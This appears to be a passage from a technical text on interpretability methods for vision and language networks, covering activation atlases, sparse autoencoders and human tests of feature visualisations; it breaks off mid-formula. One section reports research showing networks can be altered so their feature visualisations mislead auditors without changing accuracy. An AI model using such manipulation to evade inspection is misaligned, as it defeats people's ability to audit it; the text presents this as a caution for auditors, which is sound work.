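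This is stronger evidence than a plausible picture, because the atlas led to a specific prediction about new images. But it doesn't confirm the explanation about teeth and stitching. A test with a plain white ball would show whether the stitching matters. Carter and colleagues tried the method on only one network, and they point out that not every pair of classes gives a working patch. Patches designed by a computer to fool the network are much more reliable, but they don't come with an explanation a person could have thought of.

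### What an atlas can miss

Averaging the states in each cell of an atlas can hide rare ones. If a cell contains 100 states and five of them are unusual, those five contribute only 5% of the average, and the picture will probably not show them. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen cell size can hide important features. Smaller cells help, but they give the viewer more pictures to look through. In some of the team's atlases, the cells shrink as the viewer zooms in.

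The map leaves out some states. Suppose an object appears in 200 of the million photographs and fills only one of the 196 positions in each. Because the atlas takes one position from each photograph, the object would appear in the sample only about once. Taking every position from fewer photographs would not solve this, since those photographs would include fewer rare objects. An auditor looking for unusual behaviour would do better to collect photographs of the suspected cause and add their states to the map.

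The average may also be unlike any of the states in the cell. When Dosovitskiy and Brox decoded states halfway between those of two photographs, the last convolutional layer gave a simple overlay of both images. Neukirch and colleagues found that the match between the decoded image and its target state was usually worst for an equal mixture, and concluded that averaging two sets of states is not well defined in general. This should be less of a problem in atlas cells, because UMAP is designed to group similar states. But reducing hundreds of dimensions to two can put unlike states side by side. Printing the average cosine between each cell's states and their mean would show viewers which pictures to distrust.

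The map also depends on the photographs and the researchers' choices. Carter and colleagues noticed that the people in their atlas had a uniform skin colour, which they suspect reflects the training photographs. Different UMAP settings can produce a different map, and the same feature may appear in unrelated places in the maps of two layers. The researchers also tried standard clustering methods, which guarantee that each average lies near a cluster of real states. They preferred UMAP with a grid, partly because its pictures looked better and were easier to interpret. That is a reasonable way to design a display, but it means the pictures are clear partly because the researchers chose a method that made them so.

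## Which mixtures of units are worth picturing?

Activation maximisation can make an image for any direction, and even a layer of two units has infinitely many directions. Methods for choosing among them usually start with a large collection of states and look for a set of directions that can be combined to rebuild every state. This set is called a *dictionary*, each direction in it is an *entry*, and the amounts of each entry in a state are that state's *code*.

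### One state in a better dictionary

In the four-pixel network, the top bar has the state (1, −1), so both units are active. Suppose a dictionary has two entries of length 1, one along the state of each bar:

top = (0.71, −0.71)

left = (0.71, 0.71)

The state is then 1.41 × top + 0 × left. Its code, (1.41, 0), has one active entry instead of two, and a picture of that entry shows the top bar.

This dictionary only rotates the axes, but a dictionary can also have more entries than the layer has units. In the earlier example of superposition, two units stored cat, car and bird in directions 120 degrees apart, so no rotation could give each feature its own axis. A dictionary with three entries has one for each feature, and the code for an image of a cat is (1, 0, 0).

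The extra entry creates a new problem, because each state now has many codes. A cat and a car together produce the state (0, 1). The correct code is (1, 1, 0), but (0, 0, −1), or "minus one bird", gives the same state with fewer active entries. So does (2, 2, 1), though with more active entries, because equal amounts of all three features cancel out. Forbidding negative amounts rules out the first wrong code, and preferring small amounts or few active entries rules out the second.

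### What each method assumes

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, write most of the common methods as one problem. Each tries to minimise

‖A − ZDᵀ‖²

where A is a table with one state per row, the columns of D are the dictionary entries and each row of Z is a code. The methods differ in which dictionaries and codes they allow. Directions learned from labelled examples don't fit this formula, but the table includes them for comparison.

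| Method | Sign | Active entries per state | Number of entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means clustering | Every amount is 0 or 1 | Exactly one | The researcher chooses |
| Principal components (PCA) | Amounts and weights can be negative | Usually all | At most one per unit |
| NMF | No negative amounts or weights | No fixed limit | The researcher chooses, usually few |
| Labelled examples | Amounts and weights can be negative | No requirement | One per label |
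| Sparse autoencoder | Weights can be negative, amounts can't | Few | Usually many more than there are units |

**K-means clustering** sorts the states into groups and uses the average of each group as an entry. If every four-pixel image contains one of the two bars, at varying strength, and the bars are equally common, a version of K-means that compares states by angle would find the top and left entries above. But each state belongs to only one group, so an image with both bars would need a third entry for the combination.

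**PCA** does worse on the same images. Its directions are the two original units, as they were for bars that vary independently, because PCA does not optimise for codes with few active entries.

**NMF** can't be used on this layer because unit 2 has negative activations, but it suits layers that follow a ReLU. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* applies it to one photograph at a time. For a layer with 14 by 14 positions and 500 channels, the states form a table with 196 rows and 500 columns. With six groups, NMF approximates this table as the product of two smaller ones. The first, 196 by 6, shows where each group is active, and the second, 6 by 500, gives the channels in each group. Each group therefore has a direction to picture and a map of where it occurs.

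These groups explain one photograph and can't be reused for another. CRAFT, a later method, applies NMF to states from many images, so its directions can be compared across photographs. *Building Blocks* describes NMF groups as more independent and meaningful than groups found without the sign restriction, but this was an impression rather than a measured result.

Researchers can use **labelled examples** to find a direction for a concept they choose. To find a "stripes" direction, for example, they can collect photographs with and without stripes, train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart from the layer's activations, and use the classifier's weights as the direction. Been Kim and colleagues introduced a well-known version of this method in 2018. It can find only concepts that someone thought to label, and a direction that predicts a label may not be a feature of the network,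 as Olah's example of redness showed.

The picture may also depend on how the direction is calculated. In the earlier example, an amount *d* of dog and *g* of grass give the state (d + g, g). A classifier for dogs would learn the filter, a multiple of (1, −1). If dogs and grass occur independently, subtracting the average state without dogs from the average state with dogs would give the pattern, a multiple of (1, 0).

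### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, learns the dictionary and a fast way to calculate codes at the same time. In the version that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied to a small language model, the encoder turns a state *h* into a code *z*, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximate state *ĥ*:

z = ReLU(W(h − b) + c)

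ĥ = Dz + b

Here W contains the encoder's weights, b is a fixed state that both steps share, and c sets how strong the evidence must be before an entry becomes active. The columns of D are the dictionary entries. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ z_i

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt state. The second penalises the total of the amounts, which pushes most of them to zero. λ sets the balance between the two terms. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) explains why the entries must have length 1. Otherwise, the SAE could halve every amount and double the length of every entry, which would reduce the second term without changing the rebuilt state.

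Other designs limit the number of active entries directly. *Gemma Scope* (2024) describes two: TopK, which keeps only the K largest amounts, and JumpReLU, which sets every amount below a positive threshold to zero.

In the cat, car and bird example, an encoder whose rows are the three directions makes the same estimates as the later layer did. These estimates are right for a cat alone but half the true amounts for a cat and a car together. A more elaborate search could find the true amounts. Bricken and colleagues preferred the simple encoder partly because a more powerful method might recover features that the network itself can't use.

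"Towards Monosemanticity" describes dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries, trained on the activations of a 512-unit layer in a language model. The layer doesn't determine the right number of entries, so the researcher has to choose it.

### Are the chosen directions clearer than units?

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, compared these methods on an early layer of a ResNet50 trained to classify the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset. The layer had 256 channels, and they averaged each channel's activations over all positions. For each channel or direction, they took the five images with the highest activations and used another network's activations to measure how similar those images looked.

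K-means directions scored higher than single units, whether K-means used 128, 256 or 512 clusters. They also outscored directions from PCA, NMF and a sparse autoencoder, although the autoencoder's directions outscored the units. The average score was −0.0159 for K-means and −0.0188 for the best autoencoder, on an arbitrary scale.

In a second test, a program was given the images that activated a direction most and had to choose which of two new images would activate it more. The program did better with K-means directions than with units at every level of difficulty. The advantage was largest when it compared images by colour and smaller when it compared them by class label.

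These results are consistent with Bau and colleagues' finding that rotating a layer makes it less interpretable, because a random mixture can be worse than a single unit even if a carefully chosen one is better. When Klindt and colleagues added pairs of units together, many of the sums scored lower than the better unit of the pair, but a good fraction scored higher. Adding another unit helped least when the original unit was already clear.

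The comparison probably favours K-means, because it groups images with similar states. In an early layer such images tend to look alike, which raises the score. The autoencoder also learned from only 50,000 states. Klindt and colleagues had checked their similarity measure against people's judgements of units. Agreement was moderate in early layers (up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) and worse in later ones. They had no human judgements of mixtures, which the next section discusses.

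### The missing curve detectors

InceptionV1 has a well-studied family of curve-detecting units, each of which responds most strongly to a particular orientation, but some orientations have no unit. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers, using 5 billion states, and looked for detectors of the missing orientations.

To test the entries, Gorton measured their responses to artificial curves of many orientations and radii. Some entries closely matched known curve units, while others responded to orientations that had no unit. Gorton also looked at photographs from ten levels of activation, since the strongest examples alone can make an entry look clearer than it is.

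One unit in the network responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three entries, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a mistake and trained two more autoencoders with larger penalties on the code. As the penalty increased, the double-curve entry's highest activation fell and those of the two single-curve entries rose. This fits Gorton's suspicion, but it also shows that the choice of penalty affects which features appear to exist.

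Gorton presents these results as examples, not as a systematic comparison. For two of the layers, the autoencoders were trained on activations from only one of the layer's parallel branches. Gorton later found that many features are spread over several branches, so a dictionary for one branch can miss part of a feature.

### Sparse autoencoders in large vision models

Researchers have since trained SAEs on much larger networks. An SAE can rebuild a network's states well even if its entries are not easy to describe. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of SAE on three vision transformers and three sets of photographs. The SAE explained at least 89% of the variation in the states in all 27 combinations.

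To score the entries, the researchers divided each image into 16 squares and had one model caption each square. A language model then used the captions and activations from five images to guess what an entry detected. It used that guess to predict the entry's activations in ten other images, five of which activated the entry strongly. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Average scores for the SAEs ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 and did not correlate strongly with any of the usual measures of SAE quality.

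Entries with low scores may still be meaningful, because the captions might leave out what an entry detects. Chiaburu and colleagues asked the captioning model to describe only textures, shapes and colours. They also gave a similar task to 16 people, whose scores for individual images correlated with the language model's at 0.62. But the human test covered only 14 images and two entries, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87. The main comparison didn't include the networks' own units, so it can't show whether the SAEs improved on them.

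Using the entries gives a different kind of evidence. In *NeuronEye*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images. They discarded entries that were rarely active or responded to inconsistent patterns, and sorted the rest into 64 groups. Strengthening the groups relevant to each question raised the model's score on a visual reasoning test from 78.5 to 81.6. In another model, the same method improved some skills but lowered the counting score by 8.3 points. Yan and colleagues also trained new components to select the groups and feed them back into the model, so the gain can't all be credited to the dictionary.

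### Different runs find different dictionaries

If an SAE recovers the network's real features, training it again should give roughly the same dictionary. Fel and colleagues tested this by changing only the random seed. They paired the entries of two dictionaries in the way that gave the highest average cosine, and used that average as a measure of stability. For DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, they compared dictionaries of 2,000 entries:

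| Method | Variation explained | Stability | Distance from real states (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.93 | 0.06 |

(Semi-NMF allows negative weights in the entries, and convex NMF builds each entry by averaging real states.)

As a rough guide, Fel and colleagues take a stability of about 0.5 to mean that half the entries reappear in a new run and half are replaced. But the average stability would be the same if every entry had moved by about 57 degrees. Either way, a picture of one entry may show a direction that another run would not find.

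The *archetypal SAE* requires every dictionary entry to be a weighted average of real states, with no negative weights. To make this practical, K-means first reduces the states to 32,000 cluster centres. The relaxed version in the table adds a small free adjustment to each entry. It explains almost as much variation as the TopK SAE and is far more stable.

Some of this stability may come from the starting point. In the published code, each dictionary entry starts at one of the cluster centres, so two runs with the same centres start with the same dictionary. Starting ordinary SAEs from those centres would show how much of the stability comes from the restriction itself.

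Agreement between runs doesn't prove that the entries are right either, so Fel and colleagues also tested dictionaries on images whose contents were known. They made collages of four objects, such as different gems, and trained dictionaries with exactly one entry per possible object. They then checked how well the best entry for each object predicted whether it was present. With DINOv2, the accuracy was 95% for the archetypal SAE, 81% for TopK and 77% for K-means. The TopK and K-means scores are less impressive than they look, because with 9 to 20 possible objects and four in each image, always answering "absent" would be right 56% to 80% of the time.

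Another test compared the entries with the direction a classifier uses to recognise each class. With about 32,000 entries for a ConvNeXt network, the entry closest to each class direction had an average alignment of 0.17 for TopK and 0.56 for the relaxed archetypal SAE, where 1 is perfect. Perfect alignment would be surprising, because a classifier's weights are a filter, whereas an average of states is closer to a pattern.

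The archetypal entries for DINOv2 include one for the shadows of dogs and one that responds to barbers but not to their clients. Someone choosing labels in advance would probably not have thought of either.

### Random networks also score well

If a method finds features in an untrained network that are as clear as those in a trained one, it may be describing the data instead of what the trained network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models of several sizes and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each SAE entry, then used it to judge whether highlighted words in a text activated that entry.

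In many settings, trained and random models scored similarly, particularly the larger models. Scores fell close to chance only in a control that kept the trained weights but replaced every word's input with fresh random numbers each time the word appeared. One explanation is that words already form a sparse code, since each word is absent from most texts, and a random network preserves much of that structure. An entry that detects one word is easy to describe even if the network has learned nothing about that word.

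Heap and colleagues found a difference that the scores didn't reflect. In later layers of the trained models, entries responded to a wider range of words, as expected of more abstract features, while in the random models they still responded mostly to single words. Bricken and colleagues had also found that their scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. So SAEs may well find learned features in trained networks, but a high average score doesn't prove it.

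Klindt and colleagues found that K-means directions were already clearer than units in an untrained vision network. A random layer still responds differently to green and red photographs, so clustering its states could group images of similar colour. The gap between K-means directions and units therefore doesn't show that training stored features in mixtures. Pictures of directions would be more convincing if researchers showed them beside pictures made the same way from a randomised copy of the network.

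### Entries that no state can match

After ReLU, every number in a state is zero or positive, but an SAE's entries can contain negative weights. The entry (0.71, −0.71), for example, can't be a state of a ReLU layer. Like unit 2 in the four-pixel decoder, it may serve only to correct what other entries contribute.

An entry with a negative weight can still be reachable, because the decoder adds entries to the fixed state b. If b is (1, 1), adding 1.41 times the entry (0.71, −0.71) gives (2, 0), which is a possible state. The entry then means "more of unit 1 and less of unit 2 than usual". Adding more than this would make unit 2 negative, so the entry is valid only up to that strength.

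The problem also depends on how the picture is made. A decoder given the entry alone receives an off-distribution state. Activation maximisation avoids this because every image it tries produces a state the network can have. It will find an image that activates unit 1 and not unit 2, but the network may not use that combination for anything. Fel and colleagues warn that a direction unrelated to the data may fail to activate any meaningful mechanism. In their measurements, the TopK entries were much further from real states than the archetypal ones were.

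An archetypal dictionary builds its entries from averages of states, so in a ReLU layer they have no negative weights, apart from any that the relaxed version's adjustment introduces. The average of several states may still be a state that no image produces, as in the gaps between valid states in the mountain-car network. The restriction can also exclude a correct answer. Suppose every photograph contains at least as much grass as dog, so that in the state (d + g, g) the first number is never more than twice the second. No average of these states can point along (1, 0), the state of a dog without grass, so any entry for the dog would have to include some grass.

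### Features as regions

All these methods assume that a direction has the same meaning at every strength, but ReLU can break that assumption. If a later unit computes ReLU(h1 − 2), where h1 is the activation of unit 1, raising h1 from 0 to 1 leaves the later unit's output at 0, but raising h1 to 3 increases the output to 1.

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) proposes dividing activation space into flat-sided regions called *polytopes*, whose boundaries lie where later ReLU units switch on or off. Within one polytope the same units are on, so the rest of the network acts as a single linear function. On this view, a feature is a group of neighbouring polytopes that the network treats in similar ways.

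To test this, they grouped states from InceptionV1 and GPT-2 by similarity and found that most groups had one meaning. In GPT-2, this held even when they recorded only which units were on or off. They also predicted that a trained image network would have more boundaries between images of different classes than between images of the same class, relative to the distance between their states. The difference was small but statistically significant, grew in later layers and was absent in an untrained network.

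A third prediction was only partly right. Multiplying a state by larger and larger numbers changed the predicted class (from cougar to cheetah, for instance), but often where there were few boundaries. The boundaries were densest about halfway between the original state and zero. They may therefore show how weak an activation can be before its meaning changes, but not how strong.

Black and colleagues also tested directions found by NMF and concede that these seemed largely to have one meaning in both GPT-2 and InceptionV1. A network can have an enormous number of polytopes, and they had no way to break these into features that people could study separately. The evidence favours keeping directions but checking the range of activation over which each one keeps its meaning. One way to do this is to show images from several levels of activation, as Gorton did.

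### Features as curves

Some properties vary continuously, such as the angle of a line or the time of day. In Llama 3.1 8B, the states for days form a rough circle. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that the model also arranges its states for temperatures, ages and colours along curves or curved surfaces. They describe two ways an SAE can represent such a shape. A small group of entries can be active together and combine in different amounts, or each entry can cover one stretch of the curve, which they call *tiling*. The SAEs they studied used a fragmented mixture of the two.

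Suppose a layer represents orientation as a circle, and an SAE can use only one dictionary entry at a time. With 12 evenly spaced entries, the nearest one is never more than 15 degrees away, so the error is at most 26% of the state's length. With 36 entries, the error is at most 9%. The layer has no inherent set of separate orientation features, and a larger dictionary divides the circle more finely. This could apply to Gorton's curve detectors. The new entries show that the layer can distinguish the missing orientations, but they may be arbitrary points on a continuous range rather than separate features that earlier researchers had missed.

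Bhalla and colleagues argue that tiling can also explain why SAEs are unstable, since two runs may divide the same curve at different points and both be right. In the circle example, this seems to be only part of the explanation. If a second run shifted all 12 entries by 15 degrees, the largest mismatch possible, each would still have a cosine of 0.97 with its nearest entry in the first run. A stability of 0.54 would require much coarser tiling, shapes with more dimensions, or entries that really differ.

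One proposal is to find groups of entries after training by looking for entries that tend to be active together or to exclude each other. On artificial data where the shapes were known, this method recovered all of them. It is reportedly less reliable for real networks, where an entry may take part in several shapes. For a feature that forms a curve, a row of images following the curve would be a better picture than an image of any one entry.

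## Do the pictures help people, and can they mislead?

A picture of a unit or direction should help people predict how the network will respond to images they haven't seen. Researchers have tested this on thousands of people and found that the pictures usually help. Photographs tend to help more than synthetic images, and accuracy drops sharply for test images that produce less extreme responses.

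### The two-choice test

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the test that most later studies use. On one side of a screen, a participant sees nine reference images that strongly activate a unit, and on the other side, nine that activate it weakly. Between them are two new photographs, and the participant chooses the one that activates the unit more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. In convolutional networks, these studies treat a whole channel, averaged over all positions, as one unit.

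Two experiments compared photographs with synthetic images, made by activation maximisation, as reference images for units of InceptionV1. In the first, ten people answered correctly 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with synthetic images. Without reference images, they were close to chance. In the second, with 23 people, the figures were 91% and 72%. Photographs also made people more confident and, in the first experiment, almost four seconds faster when they answered correctly.

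Experts did no better than lay people. Units that earlier researchers had picked for their clear pictures were only slightly, and not significantly, easier than random ones. The number of images mattered more. When participants saw only one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, accuracy fell to 73% for photographs and about 64% for synthetic images.

Photographs may have an unfair advantage in this test, because the images people had to choose between were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that the aim is to understand how units respond to ordinary images. That aim is reasonable, but the test doesn't address the main argument for synthetic images, which is that they separate what causes a response from what merely accompanies it.

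### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested that argument directly in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a plain square covering a different area. One square reduced the activation as much as possible, and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more, which should be easy for anyone who knows what causes the response.

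| Help given, or rule followed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Photographs, alone or in other displays | 66% to 67% |
| No reference images | 60% |
| Rule: choose the copy that hides less of the main object | 63% |
| Rule: choose the copy whose square covers the plainer area | 63% |

Synthetic images helped, but no more than photographs did. With synthetic images, people scored only about four points higher than two simple rules that ignore the unit. Two of the researchers took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. The squares were all the same size and shape, so they may often have covered the relevant part imprecisely. A more precise method might show a larger benefit.

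### Larger networks and less extreme images

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the two-choice test on 767 units from nine networks, with more than 1,900 people. With photographs as references, accuracy was about 80% for every network. No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), though they had expected that larger networks, or networks trained on more images, might have clearer units. Photographs beat synthetic images in every network where they compared the two. They didn't make synthetic images for the vision transformers because they knew of no generally accepted method.

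They then made the test harder for two versions of ResNet-50. Participants had to choose between photographs from the 99th percentile of activation instead of the most extreme ones in ImageNet. Accuracy fell steeply when the references were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic images. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more strongly than 99% of photographs do, so the participants had learned little about the unit's behaviour beyond its strongest responses.

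The drop may occur because the weaker responses have a separate meaning, which the reference images could not have shown. Zimmermann and colleagues consider this unlikely because the activations formed one smooth distribution without separate peaks. However, several overlapping meanings could also produce a smooth distribution, so polysemantic units may explain part of the drop.

### Replacing the participants with a program

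Testing people is too expensive to cover whole networks. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, therefore had a program take the two-choice test. It uses DreamSim, a measure of image similarity that its developers tuned to human judgements. For each of the two test photographs, the program calculates

Δ = average similarity to the strongly activating images − average similarity to the weakly activating images

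and favours the photograph with the larger Δ. For example, suppose the correct photograph has average similarities of 0.6 and 0.3, so its Δ is 0.3. If the wrong one has 0.4 and 0.5, its Δ is −0.1, and the program chooses correctly. A unit's score is the program's estimated probability of being right, averaged over 20 such tests.

The scores correlated with people's results at 0.98 for the averages of whole networks and 0.80 for individual units, close to the maximum of 0.82 that the noise in the human data allows. Zimmermann and colleagues also used the program to pick units that it rated very easy or very hard, and new participants found them easy or hard as predicted.

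They scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and more accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of roughly −0.5. Similarly, within a single training run, a ResNet-50 scored highest after its first pass through the training photographs, and its score then fell as its accuracy improved. The researchers suggest that more complex detectors replaced simple ones, such as those for colours.

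The same network scored above chance before any training, when its units depended heavily on colour. As with the scores for sparse autoencoders in random language models, a high score doesn't show that training gave the unit a meaning.

### Do mixtures do better than units?

All these tests used single units. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, compared units with mixtures of units. The version they revised in March 2026 reports three experiments, for which they recruited 481 people and analysed the answers of 392. They chose 80 units from each of two networks, ResNet50 and VGG16, and found one mixture to compare with each unit:

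1. Collect the 300 photographs that activate the unit most.
2. Use NMF, which rebuilds states by addition alone, to find ten directions in the layer's states for those photographs.
3. Keep the direction that is most often the strongest of the ten.

One group of participants then took the two-choice test with photographs for the units, and another group took it with photographs for the mixtures.

| Network and test | Mixtures | Units | Difference |
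|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original test | 83.5% | 78.8% | 4.7 points |
| ResNet50, with a control for image category | 85.1% | 76.2% | 8.9 points |
| VGG16, with the same control | 81.5% | 77.1% | 4.4 points |

In one trial, the weakly activating photographs showed monkeys, so a participant could reject a test photograph of a monkey without knowing what the unit did respond to. To control for this shortcut in the second and third experiments, Colin and colleagues looked for weakly activating photographs from the same categories as the strongly activating ones, moving to broader categories if they couldn't find enough. They dropped one unit for which this failed. After looking through the trials themselves, they judged the control only partly successful.

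If this shortcut had produced the mixtures' advantage, the control should have reduced it. In ResNet50, the advantage grew instead. However, the two experiments used different people, and each accuracy has a margin of error of about 1.5 points.

Mixtures also helped more in deeper layers. The correlation between accuracy for mixtures and depth was 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16. For units it was 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. The contrast between mixtures and units is much clearer in ResNet50.

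The two networks looked about equally easy to understand when judged by their units, but ResNet50 looked easier when judged by mixtures. Its mixtures were also spread over more units, so pictures of single units may have hidden more of what it represents.

The study covers only two networks, both convolutional. It also fitted each dictionary to one unit's top images, so it doesn't show how well people would understand a dictionary for a whole layer. The procedure may also favour mixtures, because sorting a unit's top photographs into ten groups and showing the most common group should give a more uniform set even if the network doesn't treat that group as a feature. Repeating the procedure on an untrained network would show how much of the gain comes from the sorting. In a separate check, however, the network's decisions were at least as sensitive to the mixtures as to the units.

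Results for sparse autoencoders are less encouraging. In an exploratory comparison, Zimmermann and colleagues used their program to score two kinds of autoencoder against the original units and found no systematic difference. This doesn't contradict the result with people, because the comparison used a program instead of human judgments and autoencoders instead of NMF mixtures. But the human result for NMF mixtures may not extend to autoencoders.

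### Passing the test by elimination

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how often people could find the right answer by ruling out the wrong one. They kept the weakly activating reference images but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the ranking, the 25,000th of 50,000. These mid-ranked photographs contain almost no information about what the unit detects. Participants were still right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

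In the 2023 study, people scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Those scores are 23 points above the new baseline for ResNet-50 and more than 26 points above the one for ViT-B/32, so ViT-B/32 ranks higher once the baselines are subtracted.

Colin and colleagues replaced the two-choice test with tasks that people couldn't solve by eliminating a wrong answer. Participants studied photographs, heat maps and a synthetic image for one entry of a sparse autoencoder. They then either clicked where they expected the entry to respond in a new photograph or described what it represented. The study covered six vision transformers and 377 people. In the clicking task, where a score of 50 is chance, a transformer trained on labelled photographs scored 86. Four general-purpose models of the same size, including DINOv2 and CLIP, scored between 71 and 80.

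People were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's entries, yet DINOv2 ranked last on pointing and on agreement between different people's descriptions. Viewers' confidence that they understand a picture is therefore poor evidence that they do. Because everyone saw all three kinds of display together, we can't tell from the study whether the synthetic images added anything.

### Pictures unrelated to ordinary behaviour

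Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone can alter a network so that its synthetic images no longer reflect how it handles photographs. In one altered network, all 512 units of a layer had almost the same synthetic image, although they still responded differently to photographs. That network's accuracy didn't change, and another's fell by less than half a percentage point. Synthetic images could therefore mislead an auditor who relies on them to check a network that somebody else trained, and an accuracy test would not reveal the problem.

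A later paper, *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024), reports that the pictures can be manipulated without altering the network's architecture. It gives preliminary evidence that this also works against MACO, the method that fixes the strength of every wave in the image. The paper proposes a way to detect the manipulation, but it needs labelled test images and may be less reliable for unusual inputs.

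Pictures made from unaltered networks can mislead too. Geirhos and colleagues made synthetic images for the output classes of an ordinary InceptionV1 and compared the network's activations for these images with its activations for photographs. In the first two thirds of the layers, activations for a synthetic crocodile were about as similar to those for crocodile photographs as activations for photographs of unrelated classes were. The similarity rose only in the last third. Some difference in early layers is expected because synthetic images have unusual textures, but a picture of a late unit is still weak evidence about the steps by which a photograph activates it.

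They also found 156 channels in ResNet-50, about 0.7% of those they examined, that never responded to any ImageNet training photograph. The synthetic images for these silent channels looked as normal as those for active ones. A clear picture therefore doesn't show that the network uses the unit. Finding out what a unit does also requires looking at where its output goes, as it did in Lehky and Sejnowski's shading network.

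### What extreme images can't show

There is a mathematical limit as well. Suppose an image has two pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and consider two units:

unit A = 0.7 × pixel 1 + 0.3 × pixel 2

unit B = 0.3 × pixel 1 + 0.7 × pixel 2

Both units activate most (1) for an all-white image and least (0) for an all-black one. Someone who sees only these two images and their activations can't tell the units apart. But if pixel 1 is white and pixel 2 is black, unit A gives 0.7 and unit B gives 0.3.

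Geirhos and colleagues prove that the problem is general. For any unit in a neural network, there is another possible unit that has the same most and least activating images, with the same activations, but responds very differently to other images. No method of predicting activations from these pictures can therefore guarantee a smaller error than always guessing halfway between the lowest and highest activation. No method can guarantee a correct prediction of which of the two a new image's activation is closer to, either. These limits don't apply to very simple functions, such as a straight line in one variable.

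These results concern guarantees that hold for every possible unit, but trained units are not arbitrary. The 82% accuracy in the first two-choice experiment shows that people can often predict their responses from synthetic images. The proofs explain why that success depends on assumptions about the unit that its extreme images can't confirm. Geirhos and colleagues think the method is still worth pursuing, and suggest designing networks whose units are simple enough for the pictures to be reliable.

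### Checks for a careful user

Five checks cover most of these errors.

| Check | What to do | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Full range of activations | Look at photographs from every level of activation, including negative values where the layer has them | A description that fits only the strongest responses |
| Held-out prediction | Have people predict responses to new photographs, with and without the picture | A picture that looks meaningful but doesn't help, including one from an altered network |
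| Random directions | Make pictures of random mixtures from the same layer in the same way | Meaning that the method or the viewer would find in any direction |
| Untrained network | Repeat the procedure on the same network with random weights | Patterns that come from the photographs or the architecture, not from training |
| Intervention on the state | Weaken or remove the unit or direction, and see whether the output changes as predicted | A unit that the network doesn't use, or that only accompanies the real cause |

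For held-out prediction, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines an explanation's usefulness as the probability of a correct prediction with the explanation minus the probability without it. For synthetic images in the test with covered photographs, that is 67% − 60%, or 7 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain this small at the usual significance level, a researcher would need about 740 independent answers in each group. Detecting a gain from 60% to 83% would take only about 60 per group.

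The random baseline matters most when someone compares two methods. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), a new method for turning parts of a language model into lists of words gave higher interpretability scores than an older one, but the scores also rose for randomly generated matrices. The improvement was therefore far smaller than it would have looked without this baseline.

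Interventions need a comparison too, because removing any direction may do some harm. Researchers should also remove a random direction of similar strength, as Zhou, Sun and colleagues did with scene classifiers. Setting a unit to zero can also produce a combination of activations that the network doesn't normally encounter. Replacing the unit's activation with its value from another photograph keeps that value within its normal range, though the combination with the other units may still be unusual. Removing a silent channel would change nothing on ordinary photographs, however convincing its picture.

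## Can a state be put into words when no picture fits it?

A picture can show most of what a vision network detects, but a language model's state may represent something with no visible form, such as a relation, an intention or a guess about the user. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that early versions of the language model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. When the researchers translated the model's states into sentences, those from well before the answer began already described the user as a native Russian speaker. A picture of the Kremlin might have hinted at Russia, but it would not have shown that the model was guessing about the user. The sentences led the researchers to a likely cause in the training data, where foreign prompts had been translated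 into English but the answers had been left in the original language.

Researchers have three main ways to turn a state into text. They can compare it with the words in the model's vocabulary, insert it into a prompt designed to elicit a description, or train a second model to translate it.

### Projecting a state onto the vocabulary

A language model's last step multiplies its final state *h* by a table *U* that has one column for each token. The result,

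z = hU

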